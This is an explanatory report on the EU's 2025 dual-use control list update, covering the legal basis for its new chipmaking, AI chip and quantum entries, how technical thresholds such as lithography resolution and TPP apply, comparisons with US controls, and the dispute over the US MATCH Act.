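# The 2025 update of the EU dual-use control list and its semiconductor and quantum items

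## How the EU list works and how the 2025 update was adopted

The EU dual-use control list is the European Union's common list of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses and need a licence to leave the Union. It forms Annex I to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation, and includes uranium, plant pathogens, lasers, encryption and aircraft engines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, updates the annex roughly once a year by delegated regulation, an act that amends part of a law under a power that law grants. Until 2025, these updates incorporated changes that international groups of supplier states had already agreed.

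That changed with *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*, which replaced the annex on 15 November 2025. Alongside the usual international changes, it added controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced chips and quantum computers that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not adopted. Wassenaar is a group of states, including Russia, that agrees by consensus on which arms and dual-use items to control. All EU member states had agreed to control the new items, and several already did so under national law. Regulation 2026/2288 replaced the annex again on 20 November 2026.

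### What a listing means

Under Article 3 of the Dual-Use Regulation, anyone who exports an Annex I item from the EU needs an authorisation (the EU's term for a licence). Besides shipping goods, exporting includes emailing controlled technical data to a customer outside the EU, putting the data on a server that people outside the EU can access, or describing the technology to them over the telephone. The same items can move freely within the EU, except for a small group of especially sensitive ones listed in Annex IV.

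The EU writes the list, but national governments run the licensing. A company applies to the authority of the member state where it is established, and a licence from that authority is valid throughout the EU's customs territory. The authority must consider international commitments, sanctions, its own foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk of diversion. If it refuses, it must notify the other member states, and any of them that later receives an essentially identical application must consult it before deciding. The second authority may still grant the licence, so member states can reach different decisions under the same list.

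In 2024 member states authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion, about 3% of all goods exported from the EU, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). They refused 487 transactions, worth about €0.2 billion. Licensing lets governments review exports of listed goods before they leave, and they approve most of them.

Exports to friendly destinations face lighter checks. The regulation contains several general authorisations, which are standing permissions that any exporter can use without a case-by-case decision. The broadest, EU001, covers exports to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland (with Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom and the United States. The exporter declares at customs that it is using EU001 and notifies its national authority of the first use. It may not use EU001 if it knows,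 or the authority has told it, that the goods may end up in weapons of mass destruction or in military use in a country under an arms embargo. According to the European Commission, exports under EU001 were worth €8.6 billion in 2024.

EU001 applies to every Annex I entry except those listed in Section I of Annex II. That section covers all Annex IV items, some nuclear materials, pathogens and a few rocket technologies. It contains none of the new chip or quantum entries, and Regulation 2025/2003 replaced only Annex I, so EU001 covered all the new entries from the day they became law. A Dutch firm does not need to apply for an individual licence to ship a listed lithography machine to Japan, nor does a Finnish firm to ship a listed quantum computer to Canada.

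South Korea and Taiwan, both large chipmaking economies, are outside EU001. A second authorisation, EU002, covers exports to South Korea, but only for a short list of older entries. Two narrower authorisations also cover some countries outside EU001. EU003 allows an exporter to return repaired or replacement goods to the original end user in a number of countries, including China, within five years of the original authorisation. EU007 allows a company to share controlled software and technology with wholly owned subsidiaries in countries such as South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia, under fairly strict conditions. The European Parliament and Council drafted both in general terms with specific exceptions, which do not mention the new entries.

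### Reading an entry number

Each entry has a five-character code, and the code for chipmaking equipment, 3B501, is a convenient one to take apart. The opening 3 is the category, electronics; computers are category 4. The letter gives the type of item: A for equipment and components, B for test, inspection and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, meaning know-how. Of the three remaining digits, the first indicates where the control came from. Outside the nuclear category, which has its own pattern, the digits work like this:

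| First of the three digits | Origin of the control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wassenaar Arrangement | 3B001, chipmaking equipment |
| 1 | Missile Technology Control Regime | 9A117, staging mechanisms for missiles |
| 2 | Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1C230, beryllium |
| 3 | Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) | 1C351, human and animal pathogens |
| 4 | Chemical Weapons Convention | 1C450, toxic chemicals and precursors |
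| 5 | Agreement among EU member states, without a Wassenaar decision | 4A506, quantum computers |

3B001 and 3B501 both cover chipmaking equipment, but Wassenaar agreed only to the first. (A 5 at the front of a code, as in 5A002, instead marks the telecommunications and information security category.) The "500 series" was new in 2025. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a client alert from the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the update as the first to include emerging technologies on which the international regimes had not agreed.

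### From the Wassenaar deadlock to a common list

Wassenaar needs consensus, so any participant can block a new entry. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), published on 24 January, said that Russia had reportedly blocked important controls on emerging technologies. For this the Commission cited testimony to a US Senate committee, and no record from Wassenaar itself. By September 2025 the Commission no longer qualified its account of Russia's role. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the version of the update that went to Parliament and Council, attributes the small number of list changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour after its attack on Ukraine.

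A law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*, goes further and says that Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the Wassenaar list since 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the EU's own updates, which included Wassenaar changes from 2023 and later years. Wassenaar members still agreed on some changes, but apparently not on the advanced chip and quantum items that many of them wanted.

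Several EU governments drew up their own control lists rather than wait for the EU list to be updated. Spain published a national list in May 2023 that included quantum computing, and the Netherlands followed in June with one on chipmaking equipment. That November, Finland opened a consultation on a draft covering chips and quantum computers. Hogan Lovells counts France, Germany, Italy and Sweden among the states that also adopted lists of emerging technologies, and notes that the lists may differ in language, legal form and coverage.

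Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation allows a member state to control items outside Annex I for reasons of public security or human rights, and requires it to notify the other member states and the Commission. The Commission then publishes a compilation of all the national lists, the first of which appeared on 20 October 2023. Article 10 allows one state to require a licence for an item in the compilation because another state has listed it, but only if its authority has first informed the exporter that the item may be intended for a use that raises public security or human rights concerns. For example, a Belgian exporter of an item on the Spanish list may need no licence until the Belgian authority informs it of such a concern.

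In the White Paper, the European Commission criticised how this worked. A government did not have to consult anyone before adopting a list, and afterwards it had no way of knowing which other states had taken it up. Some countries' laws did not let the authorities openly apply another state's list, so they could act only through private notices to individual firms. To illustrate the resulting loophole, the Commission described a Spanish exporter that cannot get a licence at home. The exporter sells to a customer in another member state that has no such control, and the customer legally ships the goods out of the Union, so the Spanish control only moves the business elsewhere. The Commission also worried that a single government with a technology that others want to restrict is easier to pressure than 27 acting together.

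The Commission's short-term remedy was to add the blocked items to Annex I, either through an ordinary law adopted jointly by Parliament and Council or through a delegated act. A delegated act was possible only if the member states could confirm that they had made international commitments to control the items. The Council of the EU's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) followed in May. In April 2025 the Commission also recommended that governments coordinate their national lists before adopting them, as summarised in the slides *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*.

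On 23 May 2025, the member states confirmed to the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items. The Commission sent the documents to Parliament and Council on 5 June and consulted the Dual-Use Coordination Group, its committee of national export control experts, on 12 June. It adopted the delegated regulation on 8 September. Parliament and Council then had two months to object, and an objection from either would have stopped the regulation. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the text appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November, after that period had ended. It took effect the next day. Besides chips and quantum technology, the update added high-temperature coatings, 3D-printing machines and metal powders, and peptide synthesisers.

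Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* presents the 2025 update as a centralisation of competences that would shield individual states from outside pressure. The shielding effect is plausible, and close to what the Commission had argued. But calling the update a centralisation of competences overstates the change, because the definition of the items moved to Brussels while national authorities kept every licensing decision.

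### Did the Commission have the power?

The Commission chose the quicker of its two routes, which raises the question of whether it could lawfully add the controls that way. Under Article 17(1), the European Parliament and Council allow it to amend Annex I only in conformity with commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the international control regimes, or by ratifying treaties. No treaty was involved, and Wassenaar had not adopted the controls.

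In the explanatory memorandum, the European Commission reads the power as including commitments that member states have made as members of Wassenaar but that Wassenaar has not yet added to its list. This reading relies on the wording of Article 17, which refers to what states have accepted and does not mention a list that a regime has adopted. A state that supports a proposed control within Wassenaar and undertakes to apply it whatever Russia does has arguably accepted a commitment as a member. On this view, Russia can keep an item off the Wassenaar list but cannot prevent the other participants from committing to control it.

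The objection is that this leaves the words "as members of" with very little meaning. In a body that works by consensus, members take on a commitment by agreeing to it together. If a promise by some of them is enough, the 27 governments can open Annex I to amendment whenever they like by declaring that they had Wassenaar in mind, and Article 17 no longer sets a limit. The memorandum does little to settle this, because it gives the date of the member states' notice but not the form of their commitments or to whom they made them. The objection is also constitutional, because Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union confines delegated acts to the non-essential elements of a law, and whether the EU should control technology that the international regimes do not is arguably a basic policy choice. Parliament could have amended the list of new items in an ordinary law,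 but the delegated procedure allowed it only to accept or reject the whole annex.

Both sides can quote the Commission's earlier statements. In the White Paper, the Commission wrote that the EU lacked the legal provisions to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, except in very limited areas such as cyber-surveillance. But the same document described the delegated route and its condition sixteen months before the member states declared the condition met, so nobody could claim to be surprised. The political presentation was less careful than the legal one. According to Hogan Lovells, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called the 2025 changes a significant shift away from reliance on international consensus, whereas the legal argument in the memorandum depends on the changes being an application of commitments made inside a consensus body.

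Defenders reply that all 27 states agreed and that neither Parliament nor the Council objected, though either could have blocked the regulation alone. This rebuts any suggestion that the Commission imposed controls on unwilling governments. It is a weaker answer to the legal point, because a failure to object does not amend Article 17, and a court interpreting the article would begin with its wording. The Commission's reading of that wording is possible but strained.

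In January 2024 Cyprus was the only member state outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it could not have accepted the commitments as a member, but this is not a decisive counterexample. According to the recital in the European Commission's regulation, the member states accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and the "also" allows for a state that accepted them in another capacity. Cyprus has also had to apply every earlier Wassenaar control in Annex I without having had a vote on it. Eight member states were likewise outside the missile regime, whose controls the annex also contains. If Article 17 required each state to be a member of the regime in question, much of the list would be invalid, not just the 500 series.

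No court appears to have ruled on this. The deadline for challenging Regulation 2025/2003 directly in the EU's courts passed in early 2026. An exporter that is refused a licence, or prosecuted for shipping without one, could still raise the point before a national judge, who could refer it to the Court of Justice. A company is the most likely challenger, since every government is on record in favour of the controls.

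### The second use of the method

The Commission has since updated the list again in the same way. The Council's working party on dual-use goods had this update before it in January and April 2026, as the Austrian Parliament's register entry *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) shows. The Commission announced the update on 14 September. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), it combined decisions that three regimes, including Wassenaar, took in 2025 with additional commitments that member states had accepted within Wassenaar. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a notice from a trade-software company, reports that the update was published as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288 on 19 November and entered into force on 20 November. The regulation's publication started a new period for direct legal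 challenges, which runs into February 2027.

The Commission's power to adopt both updates came up for renewal between them. Parliament and the Council had granted it for five years from 9 September 2021, with an automatic five-year extension unless either opposed it at least three months before the end. The Commission was supposed to report on its use of the power nine months before the end, in December 2025. The European Commission's *Report on the delegation of power to adopt delegated acts* (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, about six weeks after the deadline for opposing the extension. In it, the Commission lists seven delegated acts, including Regulation 2025/2003, restates its view that the power covers commitments made "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and asks for the tacit extension. Neither Parliament nor the Council seems to have opposed the extension, though either can still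 revoke the power at any time.

A firmer legal basis would require new legislation, and the Commission has begun the review that could lead to it. In 2024 it planned to start evaluating the Dual-Use Regulation in the first quarter of 2025, but it announced the launch only in June 2026, in the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* gives the period for public comments as 23 July to 15 October. Under the regulation, the Commission has until 10 September 2028 to report its findings. The White Paper left open whether the EU should have an express power to introduce its own common controls when the international regimes cannot agree. If Parliament and the Council granted that power, the Commission would no longer need to base every new entry in the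 500 series on a Wassenaar commitment.

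## The first case: a lithography machine and other chipmaking equipment

A lithography machine prints the pattern of a chip onto a silicon wafer. It shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and a lens projects a reduced image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The Dutch company ASML leads the world market for these machines. Before the 2025 update, the EU's common list covered ASML's most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). It did not cover the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which ASML still sells to Chinese chipmakers. The new entry 3B501 added the more precise DUV machines and left the others to national law.

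### One machine, two results

Two entries deal with these machines: Wassenaar's 3B001.f.1 and the EU's own 3B501.f.1. Both cover any machine whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, and that includes EUV. For longer wavelengths they use the minimum resolvable feature size (MRF), a measure of how fine a pattern the machine can print:

MRF = wavelength × K factor ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but an immersion machine reaches 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The K factor accounts for the rest of the printing process, such as the design of the mask and the quality of the coating, and each entry fixes it at a single value. Both entries set the limit at 45 nm.

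A 193 nm immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35 falls outside 3B001 in the European Commission's 2025 text. That entry uses a K factor of 0.35, which gives an MRF of 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm. The scanner would need an aperture of about 1.50 to be covered, which no water-immersion machine has. 3B501 uses a K factor of 0.25, the theoretical minimum for a single exposure. This gives the same scanner an MRF of about 36 nm, so 3B501 covers it. The two figures differ only because the entries make different assumptions about how well the owner can use the machine. ASML gives the resolution of its immersion scanners as 38 nm, much closer to the second figure. A "dry" 193 nm machine, which uses no water and has an aperture of at most 0.93, has an MRF of about 52 nm even with the lower K factor, so it falls outside both entries.

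The second condition in 3B501 is a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.50 nm or less. This is how accurately the machine aligns a new pattern with one it printed earlier. Chipmakers can print features finer than the MRF by exposing a layer several times, with each pattern fitting between the lines of the last, but small alignment errors then ruin the chip. Overlay also distinguishes one generation of immersion scanner from the next, since they share the same wavelength and aperture.

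ASML's published specifications give an overlay of 1.4 nm for its NXT:2000i and 1.6 nm for the older NXT:1980Di. Because of this 0.2 nm difference, 3B501 covers the first machine but not the second. Better overlay means more working chips per wafer, so the threshold has some meaning, but it does not separate machines that can make advanced chips from those that cannot. Evertiq's *China 'dissatisfied' with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* describes the older NXT:1970i and 1980i as designed for 7 nm-class technologies.

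### What the Netherlands controls alone

The Dutch government had set the same limit two years earlier. Its first order on chipmaking equipment, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), took effect on 1 September 2023. ASML said at the time that it would need licences for the NXT:2000i and later immersion systems. The order lets the government withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy. ASML reported on 1 January 2024 that the government had partially revoked a licence for two newer models, affecting a small number of customers in China.

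The government then extended the order twice. From 7 September 2024 it covered the NXT:1970i and 1980i. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact* (2024), the government cited the use of such equipment to make chips with "advanced military applications". ASML expected no impact because it already needed US licences for these machines and would now apply to the Dutch government instead. The second extension, from 1 April 2025, added measuring and inspection equipment. Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment* reports that ASML again expected no effect on its business, and that the Netherlands had first introduced the controls under US pressure to limit shipments to China.

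When 3B501 became law, the Dutch order overlapped with it. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) replaced the order's annex and repealed a separate Dutch order on additional dual-use controls, clearly to remove duplicates. It appeared on 24 November and applied from 15 November, the day the EU list changed.

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), dated 8 May, still records a Dutch licence requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment. According to Lester's *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), the Dutch list that July covered lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment, with related software and technology. The list cannot repeat Annex I, so its lithography entry must cover machines that 3B501 does not, most likely the older immersion scanners of the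 2024 extension.

They most likely stayed national because the 500 series could include only items that all 27 governments had accepted. The Netherlands made the 2024 extension to match US rules, and no other member state has a company that makes such scanners.

Under this division, an older scanner can be harder to export than a newer one. The EU001 general authorisation covers only Annex I items, and the only Dutch national general authorisation recorded in the Official Journal is for information security products. National lists normally apply to every destination outside the EU. Unless the Dutch entry makes an exception, ASML can therefore ship its newer scanners to Japan under EU001 but needs a specific Dutch licence to send an older, less precise one.

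### The other new equipment controls

Several other parts of 3B501 concern the gate-all-around transistor. A transistor is a switch in which an electrode called the gate turns the current through a channel on or off. In the previous generation of advanced chips, the channel is a thin fin with the gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely, which reduces leakage and lets chipmakers shrink the transistor further.

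To build one, a chipmaker grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon germanium, then removes the silicon germanium so that thin silicon sheets are left hanging with space around them for the gate. The new list covers equipment for both steps:

- **Silicon epitaxy** is the growth of crystal layers on the wafer. 3B501.a.4 covers equipment for growing silicon or silicon germanium that has a chamber for cleaning the wafer surface first and a deposition chamber designed to work below 685 °C. The older 3B001.a.1 covers equipment for growing layers of any material except silicon.
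- **Etching** removes material. 3B501.k.1 covers dry-etching equipment that works equally in all directions and removes silicon germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. With a lower ratio, the process would eat into the silicon sheets as well.

A separate entry, 3E505, covers the know-how for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors. It includes process recipes, the settings for each production step, so a chipmaker in the EU that emails a recipe to a plant in China needs a licence. It does not cover know-how for qualifying or maintaining tools, or most process design kits, which are software packages that show chip designers what a given factory can make. Wassenaar had already agreed to control some software for designing gate-all-around chips, under 3D006, but not the technology for manufacturing them. The Official Journal of the European Union shows that Germany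 has national entries for the same etching equipment and gate-all-around technology, with the same thresholds and almost the same wording.

The longest part of 3B501 covers deposition, the laying down of thin films. One item is equipment that deposits tungsten one atomic layer at a time to fill interconnects less than 40 nm wide. Interconnects are the tiny wires between parts of a chip. Other items specify metals, temperatures and sequences of steps, which makes them precise, but they can easily become outdated when chipmakers change materials.

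The last group of items is used in EUV lithography. The existing entry 3B001.g covered masks for chips that were on the list. 3B501.l extends this to EUV masks for other chips, such as an ordinary phone processor. 3B501.m covers pellicles, thin membranes on a frame that keep dust off an EUV mask. Masks and pellicles cannot print anything without an EUV scanner, so these controls mainly affect plants that have a scanner or are trying to build one.

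The annex of November 2026 widened 3B501 again. AEB lists additions for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography and masks, and for cleaning single wafers. The 2025 text already covered some ruthenium processes but no molybdenum deposition. The annex also amended some existing control parameters. The figures given here are all from the 2025 text, so an exporter should check them against the version now in force.

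### How the US rules differ

The US equivalent of Annex I is the Commerce Control List, kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its lithography entry uses the same K factor of 0.25 and the same 45 nm limit, but has two overlay bands. The first ends at 1.50 nm, the same limit as in 3B501. BIS added the second in October 2023, for machines above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, which extended the controls to the NXT:1970i and 1980i.

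| Machine | Wassenaar entry 3B001 | EU entry 3B501 (2025 text) | Dutch national order | US list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | Covered | Covered | Not needed | Covered |
| Immersion scanner, overlay up to 1.50 nm (NXT:2000i and later) | Not covered | Covered | Covered from 2023, until 3B501 replaced it | Covered |
| Immersion scanner, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm (NXT:1970i, 1980i) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered from September 2024 | Covered |
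| Dry 193 nm scanner | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Outside both overlay bands |

The larger difference is that US controls reach further. The EU's export control broadly applies when a machine leaves the EU, while the United States also claims control over machines made abroad if they contain enough American parts or if their makers used certain American technology. For most goods going to China, "enough" means that American content exceeds 25% of the value. For scanners in the second overlay band, BIS reduced that threshold to zero where the machine would help make advanced chips, so a single American component was enough.

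BIS made an exception for machines from a country that has put them on its own control list, so when the Netherlands extended its list in 2024, ASML's licence applications moved from Washington to The Hague. The exception also gives the Dutch government a reason to keep the older scanners on its list, because removing them could return the decision to BIS. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to more foreign-made chipmaking tools, but exempted exports from a list of allied countries that includes the Netherlands and Japan. The exemptions let these allies make their own licensing decisions and approve sales that the US government would refuse.

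### The dispute over the MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress would remove much of that room. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a Senate version on 13 April. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* summarises the House bill as a countrywide ban on exports of DUV lithography systems to China, with restrictions on five named Chinese chip companies.

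The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give the Commerce and State departments 60 days from enactment to identify the equipment and factories to restrict. The departments would also start talks at once to persuade allied governments to require licences for that equipment throughout China and other "countries of concern", and to refuse them as a matter of policy. They would ask allies to do the same for supplies to the restricted factories and for servicing the tools there. Existing factories that belong to companies from outside those countries would be exempt from the countrywide rule.

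After 150 days, the departments would have to certify for each allied country either that it had adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm US security. They could postpone the certification once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking verifiable steps. If diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself, either directly on the allied machines or through their essential components. Its jurisdiction could extend to a foreign product with any American content, or one containing a chip presumed to come from American technology. The department could lift these controls if the ally later adopted its own.

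For ASML, the bill's most important change may be to end case-by-case licensing decisions. 3B501 and the Dutch order require a licence, which the Dutch government may grant, whereas the bill would require a policy of refusal. Under the EU list's general technology note, the minimum know-how needed to operate, maintain or repair a machine is not controlled once a government has authorised the machine's export. The bill would stop much of that work in China, including on machines ASML has already sold there.

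The sponsors argue that allied controls leave gaps. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, says in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership* that the bill will "close loopholes" and "create a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers". The second quotation refers to competition, since American toolmakers lose sales to China that foreign rivals can still make. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), Ricketts thinks advanced equipment must be kept out of China to stop the country from building its own chip industry.

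European governments object mainly to the way the bill would impose controls on allies. The Dutch government told POLITICO that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to a Chinese state newspaper article that cites Reuters (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'*). At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that EU controls were effective with "no leakage" (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*). Brussels is already preparing for the bill's passage, according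 to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026).

Šefčovič and the sponsors are partly addressing different issues. His "no leakage" claim responds to the charge that listed machines reach China without permission, and the sponsors' published statements offer little evidence that they do. The claim does not address the complaints that European governments permit too much and that machines outside their lists are still useful. The sponsors have a point about the unlisted machines, since the EU's common list omits scanners that can make 7 nm-class chips and only Dutch law controls them. But the Dutch order does cover ASML's scanners, so the real disagreement is over which licences to grant and who decides.

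ASML could lose substantial revenue, though estimates vary. 葉 reports that China accounts for about 20% of ASML's net sales and that JPMorgan expects the bill to cut the company's projected 2028 revenue by 10%. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). As of 5 December it was not law, and its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before its year-end recess. A senior European official quoted by 葉 says the White House has answered EU complaints by calling the bill Congress's own initiative. If the Senate version became law at the end of December, the 150 days would run out around the end of May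 2027, or in late August with the one permitted extension.

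## The second case: an AI chip

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run large AI models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Entry 3A501.a.16 of the 2025 list covers any chip whose digital processing units have a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more.

The older part of the list has no comparable test. It measures computers by "adjusted peak performance", which counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long. AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer, and a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero on this measure, however fast it is. The list also has an old entry for "neural network integrated circuits", 3A001.a.9, with no threshold. The 2025 text adds a cross-reference from that entry to the new one.

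### Calculating TPP

The main operation in AI computing is the multiply-accumulate: multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Nvidia lists the A100's speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so the chip's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

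Multiplying by the bit length puts fast, less precise calculations and slower, more precise ones on the same scale. The A100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is 4,992 at both. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. The chip's TPP is the sum of the values for all its processing units, calculated from the highest speeds the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

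The TPP calculation must use the chip's speed on "dense" matrices. Many AI chips can skip multiplications by zero, and Nvidia often advertises the speed its chips reach when half the values in a matrix are zeros. The H100's advertised speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits is for such a matrix. Its dense speed is half that, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The newer B200 reaches 4,500 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 36,000. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, reaches 148 trillion at 16 bits, for a TPP of 2,368. 3A501.a.16 therefore covers the H100 and the B200 but not the A100 or the H20.

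The European Commission's worked example contains an error. According to the technical note, a chip can reach 6,000 with 750 trillion integer operations at 8 bits or 300 trillion floating-point operations at 16 bits. The first figure is right, but the second should be 375 trillion, because 300 × 16 is 4,800.

The likely explanation is that 4,800 is the US threshold. The equivalent American note uses 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16, both of which give a TPP of 4,800. The EU's drafters seem to have changed the 8-bit figure but not the 16-bit one. The A100's 312 trillion operations at 16 bits therefore exceed the figure in the EU's example, but its TPP is below the EU threshold. The entry and the formula should prevail over an illustration, so the A100 is probably not covered. AEB's summary of the November 2026 annex mentions updated technical definitions but no correction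 to this example.

### Computers, graphics cards and know-how

A second entry, 4A507, covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one listed chip, so a server with a single H100 is a listed item. Related entries cover software specially designed for developing or producing such computers, and the know-how for developing, producing or using them.

Neither 3A501.a.16 nor 4A507 has an exception for consumer products. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 6,700 by the same calculation. Under the wording of the 2025 text, a shop in Germany needs a licence to send a desktop computer with this card to a customer in Turkey.

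Under a general note to the electronics category, a component specially designed for other equipment takes that equipment's control status. The note exempts some chips, including those in the neighbouring entry for chips that work at very low temperatures, but not AI chips. The maker of a powerful chip for a car's driving computer could therefore argue that the chip is not listed because the computer is not. But 4A507 lists any computer that contains a listed chip, so the chip's status and the computer's depend on each other.

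### The US entry

The American counterpart is entry 3A090. The thresholds below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which BIS has since amended and supplemented. The entry covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Below that, it adds a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with three-dimensional transistors. The test stops buyers from getting round the TPP limit by using more chips that are small and efficient.

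A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is in the stricter part of the entry if its density is 5.92 or more. A second part, with lighter licensing rules, covers chips with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. If the TPP is 2,400 or more, this part also covers densities down to 1.6. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | EU entry 3A501.a.16 (2025 text) | US entry 3A090 (October 2023 thresholds) |
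|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 36,000 | Covered | Covered |
| H100 | about 15,800 | Covered | Covered |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | about 6,700 | Covered | Covered |
| L40S | about 5,860 | Not covered | Covered |
| A100 | 4,992 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | Not covered | Not covered |
| L4 | about 1,940 | Not covered | Covered, because of its density of about 6.6 |

Every chip in the EU entry also meets the US threshold, because both thresholds use the same formula and the EU's is higher. Some chips, such as the A100 and L40S, meet only the US threshold. A European dealer can send these to China without an EU licence for a listed item, though US re-export rules still apply.

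The H20 falls just outside both of the lower American bands, with a TPP under 2,400 and a density of about 2.9. Even so, in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China.

The EU is often stricter than the US about destinations. Its licence requirement applies worldwide, apart from the EU001 countries and a few narrower exceptions. The US requirement applies to exports to China and other countries of concern, and to exports elsewhere if the buyer is headquartered in one of those countries. An H100 server going from the EU to South Korea or Taiwan normally needs an EU licence but not a US one.

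The US came close to a worldwide requirement in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced that rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November, formally rescinded it and added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to others. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt in these five countries if they meet reporting conditions.

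For China itself, in January 2026 BIS began considering applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100.

### Renting a chip instead of buying one

A company that cannot import advanced chips can rent time on them in a foreign data centre. The main purpose of the November 2026 rule is to restrict this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. BIS decides licence applications under this rule case by case.

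The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, and whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs the licence. Centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk restrictions on future supplies. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, because it does not consider them the same security threat.

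The EU has no equivalent. Neither 3A501.a.16 nor 4A507 mentions remote access, and when a Chinese company rents an H100 in Finland, the chip stays there and the customer receives only the results. The provider would need a licence if it also sent listed software or technology, but the 2025 list's computer category has no entry for trained AI models. The regulation also controls technical assistance for some weapons-related and military uses, but renting out a processor probably does not count as assistance.

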